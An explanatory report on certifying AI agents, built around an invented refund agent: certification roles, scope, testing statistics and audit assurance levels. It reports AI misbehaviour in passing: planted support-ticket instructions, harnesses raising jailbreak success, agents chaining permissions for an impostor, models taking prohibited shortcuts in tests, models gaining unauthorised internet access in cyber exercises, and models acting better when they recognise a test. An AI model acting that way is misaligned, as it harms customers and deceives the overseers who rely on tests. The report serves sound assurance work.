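# Certifying the safety of AI agents: certifiers, legal authority and disclosure over the lifecycle

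## What it means to certify an AI agent

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Electrical equipment, radio transmitters and food-safety procedures all carry such certificates. An AI agent is a deployed system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human input. An outside body would certify an agent by examining it and stating that it is safe enough for a particular use, within a stated scope and for a stated period.

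### The agent and the model inside it

The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. It changes nothing in the outside world until someone connects it to tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026).

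The scaffolding typically runs in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model's output names a tool and supplies details such as an order number. Ordinary code then runs the tool and returns the result to the model as new text, and the loop repeats until the output is a final answer. Giving the same model a different list of tools makes it part of a different agent.

Many agents share a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Even a thorough test of a shared model leaves out whatever distinguishes the agents built on it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, makes the same point about a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not meet the aim of electrical safety.

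### The refund agent

Suppose that an online shop buys an agent to answer its customers' emails. The agent reads each message, looks up the order and issues refunds of up to 200 dollars without human approval. It passes larger refunds to staff. The agent has two developers, a company that trained the model and a software vendor that built the agent around it. The shop is the deployer. It gave the agent access to its orders and payment account and set the 200-dollar limit. This example is invented, but Amazon's cloud division now offers agents that process refunds, according to *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), an article from the payments-news site PYMNTS.

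The shop would give its agent a written policy. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes one for a retail agent. The agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. It may help only one customer per conversation. Before changing an order, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It hands over to a human only when the request is outside what it can do.

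*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has six tasks set at an online shop's support desk that show some of what can go wrong. A customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and a bad reply promises it. Two customers have accounts that look alike. Someone has planted a note in a support ticket, presented as proof that the shop had promised the customer a full refund. In one task the problem comes from the business itself, which instructs the agent never to admit that it has denied a refund and to say that the request is with the finance department.

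A $200 limit written into the payment software would block any larger refund, whatever the model outputs. It would not stop the agent from sending $150 to the wrong account or promising a customer $500 by email. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts hold businesses to what their chatbots tell customers, so the promise alone can cost the shop money.

### Who does what

Electrical equipment in American workplaces has a complete chain of certification, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, describes in *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010). OSHA still runs the programme in much the same way.

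Certification requires someone to write the criteria. For electrical goods, standards organisations do this by consensus, and OSHA itself does not specify what makes a product safe. A "scheme owner" maintains the rules for the whole procedure, which set out what assessors examine, the criteria they apply and the methods they use. Much of this work still has to be done for agents, and NIST has only recently started on it with the programme described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

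A laboratory then tests a sample of the product against the criteria and inspects the factory. The certifier reviews this evidence, decides whether it suffices and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, reserves "certification" for a third party, one that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. The certifier can later suspend the certificate, which restricts it temporarily, or withdraw it. In the OSHA programme, one private laboratory both tests and certifies, then returns to the factory periodically to check that the goods still match the sample. For the refund agent, one firm could run the tests and another could judge the results.

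Accreditation is a higher body's formal finding that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. OSHA does this for electrical laboratories and calls it "recognition". It reviews a laboratory's procedures, approves it for a list of named test standards and re-evaluates it regularly. OSHA does not accept the laboratory's mark on a product outside that list. ISO/IEC note that accreditors in other fields may draw their authority from contracts or market acceptance. In most countries accreditation is voluntary, according to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the International Accreditation Forum, which closed in January 2026. A shop that sees a certificate on an agent may therefore want to ask who, if anyone, has checked the certifier.

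Relying on a certificate means accepting the certifier's tests instead of repeating them, as an employer does when buying a power tool with a testing laboratory's mark. In the refund example, the shop relies on the agent's certificate in the same way. The shop's customers, bank and insurer might also rely on it without dealing with the vendor.

Enforcement is the last step, and a scheme can lack it. OSHA's standards require approval for most electrical equipment used at work, so an employer who uses an unapproved machine breaks a federal rule. An employer also breaks the rule by using a machine that someone has modified since its approval, or one that bears only the European CE mark. Applying this design to AI agents would put the duty on the business using the agent, which knows less about the agent than anyone else involved.

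### Evaluation, audit, self-declaration and licence

Several other terms are easy to confuse with certification. The table compares them, using an office coffee maker and the refund agent as examples.

| Term | Meaning | Coffee maker | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | A test of what a model or agent does under set conditions | A laboratory runs a sample at its rated voltage and looks for faults | A tester sends 500 simulated customer requests and counts the wrong refunds |
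| Audit | An examination of records, controls and practices against criteria | An auditor checks the factory's quality records | An auditor checks who can raise the 200-dollar limit and whether the logs are complete |
| Self-declaration | The supplier's own statement that the product meets requirements | The manufacturer signs it | The vendor signs it |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement, with a scope and a period of validity | An independent laboratory authorises its mark | A certifier vouches for email support with refunds up to 200 dollars, for one year |
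| Licence | A government's permission, without which the activity is illegal | The law bars sale without a permit | The law bars the shop from switching the agent on without a permit |

An evaluation of the refund agent could look much like τ-bench, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as pairing an agent with a simulated customer, a database of accounts and orders, and a set of rules such as a refund policy. If the agent breaks the policy in 3 of 500 conversations, the certifier still needs criteria to decide whether that is acceptable. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, accordingly treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification.

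Carnahan and Phelps say that self-declaration generally suits cases where a faulty product does little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well enough. Hiring a consultant does not turn a vendor's declaration into a certificate, because under ISO/IEC's definitions an outside firm that acts for the vendor and under its control still performs a "first-party" assessment. The shop's own trial of the agent before purchase is "second-party", because the shop has a user's interest in the result.

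Certification effectively becomes licensing when the law forbids release without it. NTIA considered licensing for AI and judged it impractical for all AI systems because so many products will contain one. Some commenters, including OpenAI, supported licences for future, highly capable models. Others warned that licensing would protect large incumbents from competition by start-ups. Neither group was considering systems like a 200-dollar refund agent, for which the case for a licence looks weaker because the likely harm is smaller and the requirement would burden far more businesses.

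A certificate is also not a warranty. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not in itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. If the certified agent pays the wrong person, the certificate alone does not require anyone to reimburse the shop.

### What the buyer cannot see

The economic argument for certification is older than today's agents. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) applied it to AI in general in *AI Certification*. Schuett (2021), one of the paper's four authors, called the paper the first research study of the subject in a summary with the same title. The paper starts from information asymmetry, where the seller knows things about the product that the buyer does not. This leaves the buyer with a selection problem (how to pick a good supplier) and a monitoring problem (how to tell whether the supplier keeps to the agreement).

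Some of the hidden facts show up only across many conversations. A single shop may never see enough of them to tell whether the refund agent treats all groups of customers alike, but an organised third party can collect enough data to find out. Cihon and colleagues call such facts "credence attributes". They use "Potemkin attributes" for facts that can't be established without inside information, such as how much testing the vendor did before release. More data from customers will not reveal these, so a certifier needs access to the vendor's records.

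The gap can make careful testing unprofitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful testing costs a vendor 30,000 dollars per customer, and that a shop would pay 50,000 dollars extra for an agent it knew to be well tested. If half the agents on sale are well tested and the shop cannot tell which, an agent picked at random is worth only 25,000 dollars extra, which does not cover the testing. Careful vendors then cut back on testing or leave the market, and the shop, expecting this, pays nothing extra. A perfectly accurate certificate would make careful testing profitable again if it cost less than 20,000 dollars per customer, the difference between what the testing is worth and what it costs.

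The result depends heavily on the certifier's accuracy. Suppose every vendor applies, and the certifier passes all the well-tested agents but also a quarter of the poorly tested ones. Four in five certified agents are then well tested, and the shop will pay 40,000 dollars extra for one, which leaves 10,000 to cover the certificate. If the certifier passes two-thirds of the poorly tested agents, nothing is left to cover it.

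Cihon and colleagues call the gap between the certificate and the facts "symbol-substance decoupling". To narrow it, they recommend that assessors examine the product continuously and collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They also describe "means-ends decoupling", in which certified products meet the criteria but meeting them does not achieve the certification's goal. For example, a standard for refund agents that measured only courtesy and speed of reply could certify an agent that sends refunds to the wrong people.

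The evidence that certification changes what companies do comes from fields older than AI. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. The studies found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that those practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations, and they may exist only because well-run companies are more likely to apply for certification.

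Much of the AI certification that existed in 2020 had little to do with products of this sort; the seven programmes in the paper's survey included a Finnish civics course and a Canadian university's executive education programme. The information gap has not closed since. For the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no public information in 135 of 240 safety-related fields, and only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. The index covers only public information, so a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, though a small shop probably will not.

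In the economic model in *Delegation Rights* (2026), a certificate can also serve as a rule-based condition for access to a platform. Once an agent meets the standard and a user has authorised it, the platform can no longer exclude it arbitrarily.

Companies have been deploying far more agents since 2025. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that doubts about reliability, security and trustworthiness hold adoption back, and that AI auditing is still immature. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that people who answered NIST's questions on agents also worried about security. California is suing OpenAI over 700 agents that allegedly attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents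 Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

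## What the certificate covers: model, agent, permissions or organisation

A certifier first has to decide what the certificate covers. For the refund agent, it could cover the model, the agent, the agent together with the permissions the shop gives it, or the company that builds or runs it. The vendor could put a certificate for any of these on its website, and a shop could easily mistake one for another.

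| Object of the certificate | What the certifier examines | What a buyer learns from a pass | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The model's outputs in tests, and perhaps records of its training | The model behaves acceptably under the test conditions | Instructions, tools and permissions that others add later |
| Agent | The model, its instructions and its tools, running as one system | This version behaves acceptably in the test environment | The limits, data and accounts that a particular shop gives it |
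| Agent with permitted scope | The same system, plus its allowed tasks, data, spending limits and autonomy, and whatever enforces them | This version is safe enough for this job | Uses outside the scope, and the effects of other agents |
| Organisation | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records | The company has a working process for managing AI risks | Whether any particular agent is safe |

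### The model

The model is the easiest of the four to identify. *AI Identity* (2026) describes it as the weights (the numbers that training produces), the architecture and the training history, which stay the same until someone retrains the model. An agent's identity also includes its instructions and tools, and may last for only one session.

A buyer would still need to know that the agent runs the certified model. Developers usually publish a "model card" describing a model's training data, intended use and test results, but *AI Identity* points out that the card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

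A more serious problem is that a model's behaviour can change once it is inside an agent. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four GPT models into five "harnesses" (another word for scaffolding) for scientific research. They sent each agent, and each model alone, the same 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer gave real help. GPT-5.2 alone failed on 2% of plainly worded requests, compared with 20% inside the ChemToolAgent harness and 72% inside DrugAgent.

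Lee and colleagues also used PAIR, an automated attack that rewords a request based on the model's previous answers. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38–60% when the model ran inside the five harnesses. Some combinations of model and harness were safer than the model alone. The CACTUS harness, for example, cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-5.2 by 20 percentage points. The individual figures are rough, because GPT-5.5 judged the answers and they ran PAIR only once. They also don't know which parts of a harness cause the changes. But the differences are large enough that testing the model can't replace testing the agent.

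### The agent and its permissions

Testing the whole agent solves this problem for the version the certifier tests, but a business agent is often unfinished when it leaves the vendor. Companies configure agents on platforms such as HubSpot's, and Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product. The platform can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. For example, a vendor could get a refund agent certified with a $50 limit, and a shop could then raise the limit to $5,000.

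An agent's performance also depends on its surroundings. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of 16 models with four kinds of hazard planted in the agent's environment. Together, the hazards lowered the pass rate by 38.2 points. One was prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains planted instructions, and each of the other three lowered the pass rate more. A good result in a hazard-free test environment may therefore not hold in a real one.

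Certifying an agent together with its permitted scope deals with some of this. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test evidence and to an "operational envelope". The envelope includes the actions the agent may take, the subject areas it may work in, the safety properties that must hold in every run, and the regulations that apply to its decisions. For the refund agent, one safety property might be that it never refunds the same order twice. *Delegation Rights* argues that scopes should be specific to a task, so that permission to compare products does not include permission to pay for them.

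*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) gives a procedure for drawing up a scope. The assessor lists every tool, interface and resource the agent can reach, records the risks of each in a register, and writes the agent's limits as rules that software can enforce. The paper's example is a diagnostic agent that can read patient records but not change them.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) sorts permission systems by how they enforce a user's rules on an agent. Some have no known enforcement mechanism and rely on the agent to comply. Some use another AI system as a guard, whose verdict on the same action can differ between runs. Others use AI to turn the rules into enforcement code in advance. "Refunds up to 200 dollars" on a certificate could refer to a sentence in the agent's instructions or to a check in the payment software, so the certifier should specify which.

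### The organisation

Certificates for organisations already exist. The main standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. According to DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, an accredited certifier audits the company in two stages, issues the certificate and returns periodically for surveillance audits. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a certificate covering four named services, and it passed its first surveillance audit a year later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names both its certifier, Schellman, and the body that accredited Schellman.

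The standard leaves the important choices to the organisation. Its text, reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), requires an organisation to define the scope of its management system and its criteria for acceptable risk. The organisation then chooses its controls. It must compare them with a reference list, but may leave items out if it gives reasons. Its management approves any remaining risk. The organisation must also assess the consequences of its AI systems, including their foreseeable misuse, for individuals and society.

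Two vendors could hold the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if one accepts sending 1 refund in 200 to the wrong person and the other sets its limit at 1 in 10,000. According to ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the standard manages risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which targets individual AI systems.

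Buyers may not notice the difference between certifying an organisation and certifying its agents. Salesforce, which sells the agent-building platform Agentforce, announced its certificate as "a big deal for Agentforce customers". The certificate shows that Salesforce has a process for managing AI risks, but not whether an agent that a shop builds on Agentforce will pay the right people. Still, an audit of the organisation covers things that are hard to test in an agent, such as who may raise the refund limit and who responds when something goes wrong. It also remains useful when the agent changes every week.

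### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate for one part of an agent's permitted scope. It would set the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, so even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this scale with others based on the agent's own role or its performance.

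The levels follow the user's role. The refund examples below are invented.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Refund example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | A clerk answers the email and has the agent look up the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent share the inbox |
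| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and regularly seeks advice | The agent handles the case but asks the clerk which remedy to offer |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or the action is consequential | The agent pays small refunds, and the clerk approves large ones |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch the agent or shut it down | The agent decides every refund |

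The refund agent is at level 4 if the shop's staff count as its users. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here would be the customer. Customers shouldn't approve their own refunds, so a certificate for this kind of agent would have to specify whose involvement determines the level.

To get a certificate, the developer picks a level and writes an "autonomy case", arguing that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The autonomy case follows the model of the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. For the refund agent, the evidence might include the payment software's code and test logs showing that no refund above 200 dollars went out without a clerk's approval.

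The developer submits the case with a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing. A third party, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, then runs its own private evaluations. If the agent's behaviour matches the case, the third party issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a revised case. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.

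Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure an agent's level, called "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise, it repeats the tasks while the tester approves or rejects its actions, as a level 4 user would, then while the tester gives advice, and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches that rate.

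An agent can fail the first round because it stops to wait for approval or because it is bad at the job. This method gives it a lower level in either case, which is a weakness for certification because only stopping for approval is a safeguard. A certifier should therefore also check what the refund agent does with a 500-dollar request when no clerk answers.

Level 4 also depends on the clerk paying attention, and Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests mixing known-bad requests into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A certifier could include this test in its evaluation.

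### Adding one tool to the refund agent

Suppose the shop now also lets the agent edit customer accounts, without changing the model. Someone claims to be a customer who has lost access to an old email account and asks the agent to change the address on file. The agent changes it. The same person then writes from the new address, passes the identity check and asks for a 150-dollar refund as store credit. The 200-dollar limit still works, and the agent has permission for every step.

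Certificates for the model and the organisation would remain valid, although a company with a good risk process ought to spot the problem before making the change. The autonomy certificate would lapse. Feng and colleagues hold that a change to an agent's technical specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate, such as the addition of a tool that can manipulate a database. The developer would have to submit an updated agent and case, though the review could be quicker for a minor change.

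But the agent could then get level 4 again, because the clerk's role has not changed. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools as part of its "agency", which is separate from its autonomy. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A bank that looked only at the refund agent's level would miss the change. The level is a useful entry in the permitted scope, but the certificate also has to list what the agent may do.

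### Too many combinations

The example also supports certifying the model, tools and permissions together, since paying refunds and editing accounts may each be safe when the agent can't do the other. But this could mean assessing a large number of combinations. Ten optional tools give 1,024 possible sets, and with five models and four refund limits there are 20,480 configurations, not counting changes to the agent's instructions. The problem is worse for general-purpose agents. Reid and colleagues note that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities, which nobody can write for such an agent. Many of these systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't approve them.

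One reply is to certify classes of use. A certifier could write one set of criteria and tests for "email support in retail, with refunds" and apply it to every vendor's agent. It could also offer a few standard scopes, such as read-only access, refunds up to 200 dollars, or refunds plus account edits with extra identity checks. The shop would choose one, and the software would block everything else. HubSpot's customers already configure agents by filling in templates. But Reid and colleagues point out that an agent narrow enough to assess is mostly limited to procedural tasks. That hardly matters for refunds, but it would rule out much of what people want from a general assistant.

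*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows how a certifier could avoid checking every combination of tools separately. It represents an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules of the form "an agent with all of these capabilities can also get that one". Adding a capability never removes another, so if a set of capabilities cannot lead to a forbidden outcome, no smaller set drawn from it can either. A certifier who clears ten tools together has therefore cleared all 1,024 combinations of them. A computer can do this check quickly once someone has written down the rules. However, the result concerns what an agent could do, and removing a tool can still make an agent behave worse. For example, an agent that loses its order-lookup tool might start guessing which order the customer means.

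Certifiers can also reuse evidence about the model. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators can focus on a handful of models because many agents share them, but they warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance. For GPT-6-Luna, the newest model Lee and colleagues tested, the failure rate on plainly worded requests inside every harness was within two percentage points of the rate for the model alone. Under the PAIR attack, the harnesses raised the rate by 6 to 28 points. These results suggest that certifiers could reuse some results for plainly worded requests but should repeat the adversarial tests on each agent.

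These replies make certification look practical for narrow agents like the refund agent. For general-purpose agents, Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility of approving each of an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or of letting the agent build up a track record as an apprentice does. They add that an AI system, unlike an apprentice, can't be held answerable for what it does.

### Two certified agents together

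Now suppose the shop leaves the refund agent unchanged and buys a second agent to edit accounts. The refund agent can't edit accounts, the account agent can't pay anyone, and each passes its certification. The impostor gets the account agent to change the address, then writes to the refund agent and steals the money as before.

Spera proves that this can happen in general. Suppose one agent can only change the address on file, and another can only refund whoever writes from that address. Neither agent can reach the forbidden outcome, paying an impostor, on its own, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He examined 900 runs from public benchmarks of AI systems using several tools, and 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common,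 though this figure doesn't measure how often they cause harm.

Agents can also pass requests to each other directly. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks a permission and gets another agent to act for it. The second agent treats the request as legitimate because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorisation at every privileged action and giving the receiving agent only the permissions it needs for the task. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because neither company can inspect the other's agent and a field labelled "authorised" may mean different things to each.

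Errors can spread between agents even when every agent has the permissions it needs. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that early judgments, correct or not, spread through a group of agents, and that changing the order of the agents can change the result. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes a simple test for a related problem. An agent reads a short story and answers a question with two options. If it answers correctly alone, the experimenters let it exchange messages with another agent and check whether it switches to the wrong answer. A certifier could similarly check whether an agent that correctly refuses a refund when working alone approves it after exchanging messages with another agent.

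*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes deployers responsible for testing agents together, even when each has already passed a safety evaluation. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the whole system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and running it over many rounds. But the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and the agents may change after the test. Standard scopes help less here, because the shop doesn't choose the agents its customers use. A certificate could at least list the agents the refund agent may take instructions from, and require it to treat all other messages like email from a stranger. That would not stop the impostor, who only needs the address on file to be wrong, but the shop could guard against this by holding refunds for a few days after any change of address, whichever agent made it.

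## The evidence a certifier needs and what testing can show

Once the certifier has specified the refund agent's version, permitted scope and criteria, it has to find out whether the agent meets the criteria. It can use capability tests, adversarial tests, simulated deployments and records from real use. A safety case then combines this evidence into one argument.

### Capability tests and adversarial tests

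A capability test measures whether an agent can do something. Most tests of the refund agent would check basic competence, such as finding the right order or working out a partial refund. A certifier may also want to show that the agent can't do something, such as get around the payment limit, which is harder. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to put a quick upper bound on the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR could not set a bound, and concluded that doing so through capability testing alone would require more hard tasks.

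A score may also not show how an agent got its result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, checked five models for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to the technology news site The Decoder, all five sometimes took shortcuts or prohibited actions, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A refund agent that skips the identity check and happens to pay the right person would pass a test that checked only the payment. The certifier therefore needs transcripts, the full records of an agent's outputs and tool calls.

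In an adversarial test, testers act as attackers. They might pose as another customer, plant instructions in a support ticket, or reword a request until the agent complies. The result depends on the testers' skill, their time and how much they know about the agent, so a certifier should report all three. A clean result means that these testers found no successful attack, but a more patient fraudster might find one.

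A certifier can run both kinds of test from outside, by sending the agent messages and reading its replies. But it needs the vendor's help to see the tool calls, and attackers who have read the agent's instructions will usually find weaknesses faster.

### Simulated deployments and records from real use

In a simulated deployment, the agent works through long tasks in a copy of its workplace. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios at AISI, which they describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Each scenario gave a model a cybersecurity exercise with a specified target. It also included a summary of failed attempts so far, because agents on long tasks often work from such summaries. Another AI model ran the simulation, so no action reached the real internet. The researchers counted how often each model acted against people outside the exercise.

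For the refund agent, a certifier could simulate a month at the shop, including a day when the order database is down. The certifier would need a working copy of the agent that it can connect to fake accounts. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and argues for testing whole sequences of actions, because an agent can take different paths from the same starting point. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time.

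Records from real use, such as logs, complaints, disputed payments and corrections by staff, avoid the problem of unrealistic tests. The shop holds these records, so the certifier needs access to them. None exist before release, although a pilot in which a clerk approves every refund could supply some.

The records also leave out any failure that nobody noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had reached the internet during cyber tests, and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A certifier should ask how a company searched its logs, and could test the search by planting known failures in the logs.

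### Access and assurance levels

Outside evaluators currently get whatever access the developer agrees to. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had access to the model for 10 business days and could see its reasoning. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. For METR's investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic agreed to much wider access. METR has at least eight weeks, can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

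A buyer can't tell these two arrangements apart from the words "independently assessed". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and co-authors at many other organisations. The levels describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer justifies:

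- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
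- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any materially significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

This access includes the model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest measures such as letting only part of the audit team read certain documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. When AISI and Anthropic investigated an incident together, they similarly let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions.

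The levels would need some adapting for the refund agent. Its vendor can share its test logs and let staff talk to the certifier, but it rents the model from a developer and can't show how that developer trained it. A certifier would have to get that information from the developer or rely on someone else's audit of the developer. Because AAL-4 can't currently be reached, no certifier can rule out that a vendor has hidden serious failures.

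### What 3,000 clean tests show

If the certifier sends the refund agent 3,000 independent simulated requests and finds no wrong payment, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the agent fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. An agent with a failure rate above that bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series.

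Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that handles 20,000 requests a month could still average about 20 wrong payments a month.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month this allows, at 20,000 requests |
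| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |

The agent may fail much less often than this, because the bound is not an estimate of its failure rate. But to bring the bound down to one failure a month, the certifier must test three months' worth of requests without a failure. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 32 wrong payments a month.

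Real use can supply more cases than testing can. After a month without failures, there could still be up to about three in the next month, however many requests the agent handles each month. This assumes that the requests stay similar and that staff would have noticed any failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the certifier writes 30 scripts and runs each one 100 times, it has 3,000 results, but an agent that mishandles a script may mishandle it nearly every time. In the worst case, the certifier has only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of the wrong payments, the bound doubles.

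A vendor can also get an unreliable agent through testing by retrying. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a vendor submits 14 slightly different versions, all equally unreliable, the chance that at least one passes is better than even. The certifier therefore needs the record of every attempt, including any made with another certifier.

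### Requests that the tests left out

Even a correct calculation applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 2% of the shop's emails concern orders paid partly with gift cards, the tests include none of these, and the agent gets half of them wrong. The agent would then make 200 wrong payments a month, ten times what the bound allows.

Attackers weaken the bound further because they choose their requests. Suppose one wording in a million fools the agent. 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of including it. But a fraudster who finds it can use it every day and share it with others, so the shop's failure rate depends on how many people know the trick, which random testing can't measure.

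Even a company that tests a great deal can miss a gap in its tests. In four incidents during Anthropic's own cyber tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment of this severity was present. It had never tested an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the rules. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. It says that building alignment tests representative of how a system behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

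Anthropic also considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is somewhat reassuring for a shop, since answering customer emails is very different from these exercises. But a refund agent will also get tasks that it can't complete within its rules, such as satisfying a furious customer who has no valid claim, and the certifier should include many of these in its tests.

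### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead when the model can tell that it is being tested, and simulations often contain clues, such as tool results that don't quite fit together. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two effects, which bias the results in opposite directions. In "simulation awareness", the model's reasoning treats its surroundings as fake. It may then take harmful actions that it would not take against real people, which would make the test overstate the danger. In "evaluation awareness", the model's reasoning identifies the task as a test of its conduct, so it may behave better than usual and the test would understate the danger.

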